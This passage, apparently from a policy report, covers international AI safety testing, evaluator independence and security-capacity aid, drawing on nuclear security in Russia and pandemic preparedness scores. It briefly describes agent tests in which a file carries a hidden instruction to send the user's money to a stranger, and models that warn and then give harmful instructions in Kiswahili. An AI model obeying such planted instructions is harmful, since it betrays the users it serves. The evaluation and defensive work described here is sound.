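The second test, in February 2025, checked whether models refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, which Singapore then ran on two open-weight models (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore also wrote the guide that human markers followed. Australia and Japan repeated the test in Mandarin and Japanese, and Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. Models sometimes gave a warning in Kiswahili and then part of the harmful instructions.

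The third test, in July 2025, evaluated AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money moved.

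Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, which covered fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. Singapore ran these tasks. In a separate strand on hacking, Britain, the EU and Australia ran the tests, and Kenya was one of five members that analysed the transcripts, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

Kenya's markers judged that the larger agent had acted safely in 51 per cent of the Kiswahili tasks and the smaller one in 20 per cent. With 156 tasks and a single run, a figure near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points, much smaller than the 31-point gap between the two agents.

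Two AI judges marked the same transcripts and disagreed with the Kenyan markers in 38 and 42 per cent of Kiswahili cases, compared with averages of about 23 and 28 per cent across all the languages. The Kenyan markers judged only about 35 per cent of the agents' attempts safe, so a judge that marked every attempt "unsafe" would have disagreed with them slightly less often than the AI judges did. (This comparison is derived from the published rates and ignores a few attempts that the markers could not classify.) Without the Kenyan markers, the Kiswahili scores would have rested on the AI judges alone and been almost useless.

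Kenyan staff co-authored the report, and their section on Kiswahili is public. But the report calls the agents only "Model A" and "Model B", so a Kenyan bank that wants to avoid the agent that failed 80 per cent of the time cannot identify it.

### The framework of Adan and colleagues

Adan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, wanted to know whether Kenya's position was typical. They ask four questions about any evaluation:

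1. Power: who holds design authority, and who holds infrastructure authority?
2. Access: who is eligible to use the models and computers, for how long, and can they renew?
3. Adequacy: is the test rigorous enough, and does it fit the place it is meant to inform?
4. Independence: can the evaluators choose what to test, publish the results and carry on without anyone's approval?

They record credit, such as co-authorship, separately, because being named on a report does not enable anyone to repeat the test.

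Their search for African evaluation projects turned up more than 200 possible sources, and twelve projects met the criteria. Three researchers coded each project from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | Second joint test; Georgia Tech's test of medical models; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | None in the joint test; not assessed in the others |
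| Shared | External | Third joint test | Minimal |
| African | External | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks) | Partial |
| African | Partial | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African | None used | A Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; a Rwandan review of AI in universities | Of the analysis only |
| African | African | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti (South African tweets) | High |

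Adan and colleagues' main finding is that design authority alone never gave a team more than partial independence. They note that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

Some of the coding is also debatable. It treats a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the giver cannot easily take it back, and a company's computing credits as partial control. Sunbird AI, which had a grant, therefore gets a higher rating than Lelapa AI, which had credits from Microsoft, even though grants also end. AfroBench and IrokoBench relied largely on credits but still count as external, which doesn't fit the stated rule. Recoding them as partial would not change the main finding, since their independence would still be partial.

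Working independently was not very expensive in these cases. Sunbird AI needed about 20 hours of GPU time for its study, and the SAfriSenti team had no dedicated funding and used university computers and paid cloud services. The Barcelona study ran on a single ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied its scans, and ten people from African institutions are co-authors for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. Donating a server to the hospitals would not have given them a role in the analysis.

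Adan and colleagues then coded what each of the International Network's ten members did in the three joint tests. This gave 29 records, because all ten were members during the first two tests and the United States stayed out of the third. Seven are nearly empty because the report on the pilot names only the three institutes that led it. Singapore and the United Kingdom had a recorded role in all three tests, and the other eight members had one in two.

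| Members | Tests in which each ran models | Tests each led | Tests each led or designed new parts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan and the United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya went from marking and analysing answers in the second test to writing tasks in the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either. Four members that did not lead the third test helped to design it, and Kenya was the only one of the four that did not run models.

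Canada's role makes this harder to interpret, because Canada is a rich country and it also never ran a model. It translated, marked and analysed answers in both tests. Japan ran its own tests in February 2025 and none in July. These members may have divided up the work by agreement, and Kenya may have done the same. Adan and colleagues say they cannot tell from documents whether any member chose its role, and that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. They plan interviews to find out. Twelve projects are also too few for statistics, and two of the twelve are joint tests that also appear among the 29 records, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

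### The case for letting one institute run everything

The division of work in the joint tests has good reasons behind it, even if it leaves some members dependent.

Results are easier to compare when one team produces them all. In the pilot, the three teams tested the same model on the same questions, but their scores differed by more than six points until they aligned their code. If nine members had each run their own version of the agent test, it would have been hard to tell whether a low score in Kiswahili came from the model or from a member's software.

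Security is another reason. A developer willing to give one institute access to an unreleased model may refuse to give it to nine, and every extra copy of a secret test set increases the risk of a leak.

Central testing is also cheaper. The agent test needed about 1,000 translated tools, and one platform with one set of engineers is easier to maintain than several.

Adan and colleagues don't answer these points individually, but they accept that collaboration is necessary and argue that it should build independent capacity, "not substitute for it". Under their conditions, there would still be a lead institute, but every participant would have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

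The argument about comparability is weaker than it seems, because the pilot also shows that a second team can help catch errors. Singapore's score was six points too low, and the teams looked for the error because two other institutes had different scores. If Singapore had run the test alone, it might have published 89.9. A partner that reruns the test in its own language gives the lead institute the same protection.

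The security argument applies to unreleased models, but the joint tests used hardly anything secret. The pilot, the multilingual test and the hacking strand all used models with published weights. So did half of the main agent test, and a team in Nairobi could have downloaded the smaller agent.

Rerunning 156 tasks would cost only $156 per model, at 100,000 tokens a task and $10 per million tokens. Finding an engineer who can install the platform and keep it working is harder than paying for the run.

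Adan and colleagues also understate what Kenya could already do. They find no documented right for Kenya to repeat the multilingual test, but Vij and colleagues report that the prompts and scoring were added to Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing software, which anyone can use. Both models are also open. Kenya's institute could rerun the test on new models without permission if it had the staff and some rented GPUs. That part of the gap is a shortage of resources, which a donor could fill without changing the network's rules.

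### Terms to write into a joint test

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into five conditions for a joint test and apply them to Kenya's part in the agent test. They judge that three conditions were partly met and that the one on infrastructure authority was not met. For the fifth, they find nothing public that shows how long Kenya's access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A partner could ask for four terms to close these gaps, preferably before it translates any prompts.

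- **Direct access to the models.** Each partner gets its own account, or the model's files, with enough computing to rerun the tasks in its language. It should have them before the official run, while mistakes are still easy to fix. If the model is unreleased, the partner's staff can work over a secure connection or at the lead institute.
- **One strand that the partner leads.** This has to include the scoring as well as the tasks. For Kenya, it might be fraud through mobile money, with Kenyan staff writing the instructions for the AI judge and deciding whether it is good enough to use in Kiswahili. An office of three people should start with one kind of harm in one language, because leading a large strand too early would only produce a strand that the partner leads on paper.
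- **The right to publish.** The partner may publish its own analysis, with the lead institute given perhaps 30 days to comment and no veto. The agreement should list in advance what stays secret. Canada's institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, favours openness in general, and its exceptions include data on biological weapons and working methods of attack. If the report hides the models' names, the partner's government should still get them in confidence.
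- **Renewal.** Access should last for several years and cover new versions of the models, with a named budget for it. The partner should keep the code, prompts and marked answers when the exercise ends.

The publication term has some support from other evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and to be open about the terms of their access. The letter concerns companies, but an institute that supplies the platform and the models can put similar pressure on a smaller partner.

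Renewal will be the hardest term to get. Adan and colleagues looked at the company and charity programmes that African teams had relied on and found that none offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so researchers have to reapply each time.

A lead institute might agree to these terms if it needs something the partner has. Indonesia got its contracts partly because laboratories needed its virus. The Kiswahili results suggest that the network needs fluent speakers to do the marking almost as badly, but Kenya is not the only place to find them. The agent test covered Hindi and Telugu although no Indian institute belongs to the network, and Canada handled the Farsi. Love's objection therefore applies here too. If a partner threatens to withhold its speakers, the others may manage without them, though less well.

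A foundation or aid ministry that funds partners' translation and marking has more influence, because it can make the four terms a condition of the money for every partner at once. If the lead institute will accept only one term, the partner should choose direct access, because running the test itself lets it check the lead's scores, try its own scoring and repeat the work later with other models. Kenya had co-authorship and its own section in the agent test, but neither enabled it to do any of these things.

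## Building security capacity

Unlike testing an AI system, which ends with a report, keeping it secure takes work every day for as long as anyone uses it. A donor can pay for locks and alarms, but staff on site have to keep using them, usually when nobody is checking. The US programme to protect nuclear material in Russia was probably the largest attempt to build that habit in another country.

### Fences, locks and cameras in Russia

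Russia inherited about 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in forms that were easy to steal, enough for almost 40,000 bombs. Soviet security had relied on watching workers closely and punishing them severely. After 1991 that control weakened and wages arrived late, so employees had the opportunity and a motive to steal.

The US Department of Energy began working with Russian sites in 1993, and in 1995 it set up a programme that used three kinds of equipment. Fences, strong doors and cameras kept people away from the nuclear material, seals and badges showed whether anyone had touched it, and measuring instruments and databases recorded how much there was and where. The first stage, "rapid" upgrades such as bricked-up windows, better locks and a rule that two people must be present, took six to twelve months. The second stage, "comprehensive" upgrades such as motion detectors,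 alarm stations and computerised inventories, usually took another 18 to 24 months.

Some of the simplest measures were the easiest to sustain. At Mayak, a major plutonium producer, the department laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. The blocks work without electricity, spare parts or an alert guard.

By late 2006 the department had spent about $1.3 billion on nuclear material security in Russia and other countries, and it reported that it had "secured" 175 of 210 buildings. GAO found that the department's count included 51 buildings that were still waiting for some of their upgrades. Counting only finished buildings lowers the share from 83 to 59 per cent. The difference matters because rapid upgrades leave out most of the protection against theft by employees, which the department considered one of its most pressing concerns.

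### Equipment that guards and managers did not value

When GAO staff visited nine Russian sites for a 2001 review, they saw the security equipment working at most of them but found problems at three. Staff at one site left the gate to the central storage facility open and unattended during the day so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, guards did not respond when the visitors set off metal detectors. The third had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but staff left some of them empty and kept material in the old ones.

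These decisions probably made sense to the staff. A combination lock slows everyone down several times a day, while a theft may never happen. Bunn and Kovchegin (2017), in *Nuclear security in Russia*, report that many Russians in the field still doubted that anyone would try to steal nuclear material. They also describe a national rule that required two people to enter sensitive areas together but not to stay in sight of each other, so a site could comply fully and get very little protection.

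American guards behaved in much the same way. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a US weapons plant in Tennessee. According to Gusterson (2015), a fifth of the cameras were not working that night, and guards ignored the motion detectors because wildlife set them off so often. Security specialists now study such habits as a distinct subject called "security culture", and *Exploring the human dimension of nuclear security* traces its history.

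The department also bought equipment before its partner had agreed to it. In 2001 GAO recommended a way to monitor whether the upgrades kept working, and the department responded with a camera system that would let Russian managers check that guards followed procedures. Rosatom, the Russian nuclear agency, refused to allow it at its sites. GAO reported that by 2006 the department had spent about $270,000 storing 367 cameras and other unused equipment.

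### Handing the costs to Russia

In 1995 the department expected to finish installing the systems by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001 the programme had grown, and the estimate was $2.2 billion through 2020, including $823 million to finish installing systems and $712 million to help sites run them. That is about 86 cents of support for every dollar of installation. An AI security budget that covers only the purchase is likely to fall short by a similar proportion.

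In 2002 Congress set a deadline of 1 January 2013, after which Russia alone was to pay for the systems. Officials at three of the four institutes that GAO visited in 2006 doubted that they could afford the upkeep, although a senior Rosatom official said that Russia no longer needed American help. Eight sites also had American-funded measuring equipment that lacked the certificate required by Russian law, so the Russian government might refuse to maintain it.

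Access problems were harder to solve with money. The department finished its work at one facility in 1998, and Russia then kept department staff out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in such disrepair that the department had to spend about $800,000 on it.

To prepare for the handover, project teams rated each site on seven elements:

- an organisation with clear roles
- written procedures
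- training
- knowledge of operating costs
- maintenance and spare parts
- tests of whether the system works
- control over changes to it

A 2020 GAO review found that the number of high ratings rose by about half, and the number of low ratings fell by about half, between the ratings reported in 2010 and those of 2012 to 2014. Many sites still had low scores. Congress had meanwhile moved the deadline to 2018.

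Russia ended nearly all of the cooperation in December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine. At one site, this stopped a $1 million project to move the guards closer to what they protected and a $300,000 update of alarm software. Bunn and Kovchegin also attribute the end of cooperation to Russian unease about American visits to sensitive sites and resentment at being cast as a weak state that needed "help".

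Nobody outside Russia knows how well the upgrades have lasted. The Russian government refused GAO's request for interviews, and the people GAO did interview disagreed on whether Russia had replaced the American money. The outside experts among them thought sites had probably kept up their defences against intruders but were neglecting the risk of theft by insiders. Bunn and Kovchegin judge that nuclear material was much better protected in 2017 than 25 years earlier, and they credit Russia's own efforts and its economic recovery as well as foreign aid. The programme probably did a lot of good while Russia could not pay for security itself, but that does not show that it left behind a system that lasts.

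After the break, American specialists continued one part of the cooperation, their work with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, and gave technical support on 11 regulations. The congressional ban on assistance did not cover this work because the Americans classed it as an exchange that benefited both sides, with shared costs. An AI programme could prepare for a similar break by including, from the start, some activities in which each side pays its own staff and both learn something.

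### Peer reviews, plans and training centres

The IAEA has less money for security than the United States spent in Russia, and it works only where governments invite it. Its three main tools are softer, and none depends on a single donor's relations with the country receiving help.

The best-known review service is the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service, which has carried out about a hundred missions since the mid-1990s. A government asks for a review and agrees on its scope. Experts from several other countries then spend a week or two reading the laws, interviewing officials and usually visiting a facility. They compare what they find with the international convention on protecting nuclear material and with the IAEA's guidance, and give the government a list of recommendations, suggestions and good practices that others could copy. The government can ask for a follow-up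 mission a few years later to check what it has fixed. Missions can also cover computer security.

More than 80 states have used a second tool, a national nuclear security plan. Officials and IAEA staff review the country's laws, threats, protection, detection and emergency response, list the gaps, and agree on who will close each one and when. A state that several donors want to help can then show them all the same list.

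National training centres teach guards, customs officers and regulators in their own language. Some also repair and calibrate equipment, which addresses the problem the Americans had in Russia. The United States paid for a similar centre near Murmansk, which opened in 2005 to train staff and maintain equipment for Russian military sites in the region.

Review results and plans are normally confidential. Few governments would let foreign reviewers in otherwise, because mission reports list weaknesses. Confidentiality also lets site managers admit security lapses, such as the night shift propping a door open.

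The drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders cannot tell whether anything improved. A government can present the visit as an endorsement of its security, its neighbours cannot learn from its mistakes, and researchers cannot find out which advice works. The state also decides what the visitors see. The 2013 mission to the United States visited a civilian research reactor, and weapons plants like Y-12 are outside the service's scope.

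Governments can publish parts of a security review without exposing sensitive details. Canada published the report of its 2015 review mission with those details removed. A more cautious government could publish the date and scope of the review, the number of recommendations, and how many of them it had carried out after three years, none of which would help a thief. AI agencies in neighbouring countries could exchange reviewers on those terms for little more than the price of the flights.

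### What a government that uses AI has to protect

Most lower-resource governments rent or license AI, so the model's files are on somebody else's computers. The government still has to protect the system it has bought (including its settings and connections), the data that goes through it, and the public service that would stop or give wrong answers if the system failed.

Losing a service can be the worst of these consequences. In April 2022 criminals attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, and its tax and customs systems were down for weeks. The president declared a national emergency. The attack did not involve AI, but a ministry that runs benefits or clinic appointments through an AI system adds another way for an attack to take those services down.

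| Task | What staff do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Give each person a separate account with a second login step, close it the day they leave, and let the AI system read only the records it needs | Stolen passwords, former employees, a misled system exposing everyone's records |
| Tests of resistance to malicious input | Try to make the system break its rules before launch and after each update, in the languages people use | Leaks, dangerous advice, actions nobody authorised |
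| Supplier contracts | Require notice of breaches and of model changes, access to logs, a named contact and the return of data at the end | Learning about a breach from a newspaper |
| Incident reporting | Give staff and the public one place to report problems, and give one official the power to switch the system off | Small failures that go on for months |
| Software repair | Keep a list of all software, install security updates within a set number of days, and test the backups | Attacks through flaws that the maker has already fixed |

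Access control and repair should usually come first because they protect every computer in the ministry, with or without AI. The ministry's own IT staff can do both. An AI office can contribute most on testing and contracts, where ordinary IT training does not yet help much.

The Y-12 problem will recur in any office that monitors an AI service for abuse. Suppose a chatbot gets 30,000 messages a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a filter catches nine of those but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless messages. Staff then get about 309 alerts a day, of which only one in 34 is real. At three minutes each, the alerts take more than 15 hours to read, so within a month staff will be dismissing them unread. If the filter wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, there are about 39 alerts, which one person can read properly in two hours. A filter that misses one or two more attacks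 is often the better choice if staff read its alerts.

### A farm-advice service in Kenya and India

One of the thirteen assessments by Eticas and GIZ examined a service that advises small farmers and the officials who support them in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. When a farmer asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to write the answer.

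According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the team behind the service had done serious work on accuracy. It checked answers against a prepared set of questions, measured how well the software found the right passages, and had people review sensitive topics. But the service had no structured defence against prompt injection (instructions planted in a message or document to make a model ignore its rules) and no plan for handling incidents involving AI. Because it combined data, models and software from several organisations, the assessors asked who would be responsible for putting things right after a farmer received bad advice.

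Eticas did not report any attacks on the service. The paper does not name it, so readers cannot check whether the team has fixed the gaps. But the pattern is plausible, because farmers will complain about wrong answers, while nobody complains about a missing defence until somebody exploits it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect the same pattern in other systems of this kind.

Testing can lower the risk from malicious input but cannot remove it. If a system resists 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, someone who can try 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The defences that matter most therefore limit how often anyone can try and what a success can achieve. For a farm service, a sensible set would be:

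- The model can read the approved documents but cannot reach farmers' personal records or payments.
- Only named staff can add documents, and a second person checks each one.
- Pesticide doses come from a fixed table that an agronomist has approved, and the model cannot rewrite them.
- Each phone number can send a limited number of messages an hour.
- The service keeps logs, so staff can see who received a bad answer.

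The incident plan could fit on a page. It should list who can switch the service off at night, who informs the other organisations involved, and how farmers will get a correction, most likely by text message to everyone who asked about that crop. Writing the plan would also settle who is responsible, because someone has to agree to list their phone number as the contact.

### What evaluations of cybersecurity assistance show

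Governments have helped each other with ordinary cybersecurity for about two decades, but there is little evidence on the results. GAO reviewed American assistance against cybercrime in 2023 and reported that the State Department had not comprehensively evaluated it. GAO had made similar complaints about nuclear assistance long before.

The most widely used measure of security capacity comes from a centre at Oxford University that has reviewed more than 80 countries. Its researchers interview officials, companies and others, then grade each country's policy, skills, laws and technical controls on a five-step scale. William Dutton, Sadie Creese and colleagues compared 73 countries in 2019 and found that those with higher grades had better outcomes online, even after allowing for wealth and size. This suggests that capacity matters, but it doesn't show that assistance creates it. Countries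 that take security seriously may get higher grades and better outcomes without help from donors.

Ukraine is the most encouraging case. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. In April 2022, after years of foreign assistance, the country's incident response team largely stopped another attack on the power supply with help from ESET and Microsoft. Ukraine had also had years of practice against a determined enemy, and the two attacks differed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the assistance. In both years Ukraine had its own engineers who could work with the foreign experts, while many of the poorest countries do not even have an incident response team.

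### Who could use Anthropic's restricted model

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. The company wanted defenders to repair their software before others had similar tools. About 50 partners joined the programme, Project Glasswing, at the start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

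The second group added more organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many companies and non-profits whose software others rely on. Fourteen of the countries were Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. None of these is in Africa or Latin America, though the list is incomplete and came from one unnamed person. India is the only one that is not a high-income country, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that the model went to a small number of undisclosed organisations there.

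The selection follows from how Anthropic measures importance. It chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Only about sixteen countries have that many inhabitants. A complete failure of Zambia's electricity company would affect far fewer people, although for Zambians it would be as bad as any.

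Anthropic had good reason to keep the group small, because a model that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. In early June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Organisations outside the programme therefore had little time and fewer tools to prepare.

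The US government, as well as Anthropic, can restrict foreign access to the company's models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards meant for general use, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards.

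The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not immediately check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and around 100 American organisations regained access (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day. International partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government on their access (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

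Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented because the department had long taken the view that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Whatever the courts decide, a government that relies on an American model to defend its networks now knows that it can lose the model overnight, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Unlike in Russia, where the recipient shut the donor out, the supplier's side can cut off access to restricted AI models.

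Access has widened since. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and let organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A national incident response team in Nairobi or Dhaka can therefore apply for access instead of waiting to be invited.

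Being left out may also have done less harm than it seemed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. Ten thousand flaws among 50 partners is about 200 each, and a team that repairs five a week would need 40 weeks to clear them.

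For most ministries in poorer countries, installing security updates is the slowest step in fixing software flaws. Publishing an update reveals to everyone, including attackers, that the old version has a flaw, so a ministry that takes six months to install it may be worse off than before the flaw came to light. A donor could do more good by paying for two system administrators and an inventory of the ministry's software than by lobbying for access to Mythos.

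Lobbying does make sense for software that many poorer governments share. DHIS2, a free health information system led by the University of Oslo, is used in more than 70 countries, so its maintainers should easily pass a test of 100 million people. With access to the strongest defensive models, they can protect dozens of health ministries with one repair, provided each ministry has someone to install it.

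## Measuring capacity by performance

A donor who has paid for two system administrators, or for an office of evaluators, will eventually want a figure that shows whether the money achieved anything. Such figures have been used longest in health security, where governments and researchers score countries on their ability to handle outbreaks. COVID-19 let researchers compare these scores with deaths, a check that hardly any measure of state capacity gets.

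### Four ways to score a country

A government invites a Joint External Evaluation to find out whether it can meet its duties under the International Health Regulations. According to WHO's *IHR Joint External Evaluation* (2018), officials first score their own country, and then a joint team of national and foreign experts reviews the evidence with them. The officials and the team agree on a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) for each of about 50 indicators, in 19 areas ranging from laboratories to chemical accidents.

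In the compulsory yearly self-report, officials rate their own country from 1 to 5 on 15 capacities, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*. Nobody from outside has to review the evidence.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Their researchers, not governments, score each of 195 countries out of 100 by using public documents to answer 140 questions about it.

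The fourth score covers weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Experts working for a committee of the Council fill in a long table for each country, called a matrix, and put a cross wherever they find a relevant law or measure. The committee insists that the matrix does not measure compliance, but readers can easily treat the number of crosses as a score.

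| Score | Who sets it | What raises it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint External Evaluation | Government and visiting experts, by agreement | Evidence that convinces outsiders | How staff cope under pressure |
| Yearly self-report | The government | Having a capacity, or optimism about it | Whether the capacity works |
| Global Health Security Index | Researchers, from public documents | Published plans, laws and data | Good work that nobody published |
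| Resolution 1540 matrix | The committee's experts, from laws and national reports | Laws and penalties | Whether anybody enforces them |

Isomorphic mimicry is easiest under the matrix, because a state can copy a neighbour's export-control law and receive the crosses for it without training any customs officers.

Countries tend to score themselves higher than joint evaluations do. In 2016, 127 countries gave themselves an average of 83 out of 100 for laboratories, while joint evaluations of 74 countries produced an average of 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 5, according to *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*. A score of 2.8 is 45 per cent of the way up that scale. The countries and questions differed, so optimism explains only part of the gap. Another likely reason, suggested in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*,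 is that officials may count a capacity because it is present, while outside teams check whether it works. Outside teams' scores also depend on who is in the team.

Two other WHO tools assess performance more directly. In a simulation exercise, staff respond to an invented outbreak, and in an after-action review they look back at a real one. *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* distinguishes these tools from the scores, which help to establish only that a capacity exists.

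Few countries test their capacity through exercises or after-action reviews. In 2024, 99 per cent of states filed a self-report, but there were only 19 joint evaluations, 13 after-action reviews and 33 simulation exercises. *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025) gives these counts. It was published by The Independent Panel, a group first set up to review the response to COVID-19. Even if each exercise and review took place in a different country, they reached fewer than a quarter of the 196 states. WHO recommends a joint evaluation every four to five years, but at 19 a year it would take about ten years to evaluate every state.

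### COVID-19 as a test of the scores

In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) made one of the first comparisons of these scores with countries' performance against COVID-19. They measured performance by how quickly countries found their first case and how many people had died by 1 July 2020.

By 20 February, 26 countries outside China had reported cases. The number of infected travellers a country could expect from China explained 63 per cent of the variation in how soon it detected its first case, or 33 per cent if the analysis included Nepal, an outlier. Adding the preparedness scores explained very little more of the variation.

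The result for deaths was worse, since countries with higher scores had, if anything, more deaths. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value would have meant that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. It was 0.31 for the index, on which the United States scored highest in the world, and 0.37 for the joint evaluations. Neither score predicted deaths once Haider and colleagues allowed for other differences between countries. Age did, with each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

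Three years later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, found the opposite in 183 countries. They used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) for 2020 and 2021, so a country could not look good by failing to test people. They then corrected for age with a ratio:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

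Here pᵢ is the number of people in age group i and uᵢ is the COVID-19 death rate of that age group in the United States. A ratio of 2 means that twice as many people died as would have died at American rates for their age.

The index was almost uncorrelated with excess deaths before the age correction (r = 0.11) and negatively correlated after it (r = −0.39). After also adjusting for income, each additional five points on the index was associated with an excess-death ratio 0.21 lower, against a world average of about 1.8.

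### Why the results differ

Much of the early finding that countries with higher preparedness scores had more COVID-19 deaths came from differences in how completely countries counted them. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. If two countries at those rates each lost 1,000 people per million, one would report 750 deaths per million and the other 90. The country with the better health system, and usually the higher score, would appear to have a death rate about eight times as high.

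Age affects the correlation in the same direction, because rich countries score higher and have older populations. The correlation also depended on timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that r between the index and the death rate in the large EU countries and the United Kingdom was 0.52 early in the pandemic, close to zero at the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. Early death rates partly reflected where the virus had arrived first.

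The finding that prepared countries did worse was mostly an artefact, but the opposite finding is also less certain than it looks.

Many countries do not register all deaths, so researchers estimate excess deaths with a statistical model. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and The Economist, the link disappeared. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index, so they deserve credit for publishing this check.

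In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) started from the same institute's estimates for 177 countries and corrected for under-reporting, age, wealth, altitude, smoking and other background conditions. They still found no meaningful association between any of the 12 preparedness measures they tried and either infections or the share of infected people who died. "We tortured the data looking for a relationship", Joseph Dieleman, one of the researchers, told Devex for *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong*. Higher trust in government and in other people, however, was associated with fewer infections.

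The choice of background conditions matters a great deal, because rich countries have both higher scores and many other advantages. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided missing death records by using only 59 countries with complete monthly figures. Across all 59, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly vanished within the advanced economies and within the emerging ones. Some weakening is bound to happen in smaller samples, and the 59 countries are richer than the world as a whole. But the result fits the view of Jang and colleagues that the index mainly reflects the general strength of a state.

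Geography can also outweigh preparedness. *The Global Health Security Index* reports a 2025 study in which Boyd, Baker and Wilson analysed islands separately from other countries. Among the other countries, a score ten points higher on the index predicted about 73 deaths per 100,000 instead of 100, after adjusting for income and corruption. Among the 47 islands, the score made no difference. Islands averaged 59 deaths per 100,000 and other countries 193, probably because islands could close their borders, an ability the index hardly measures.

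### What survives

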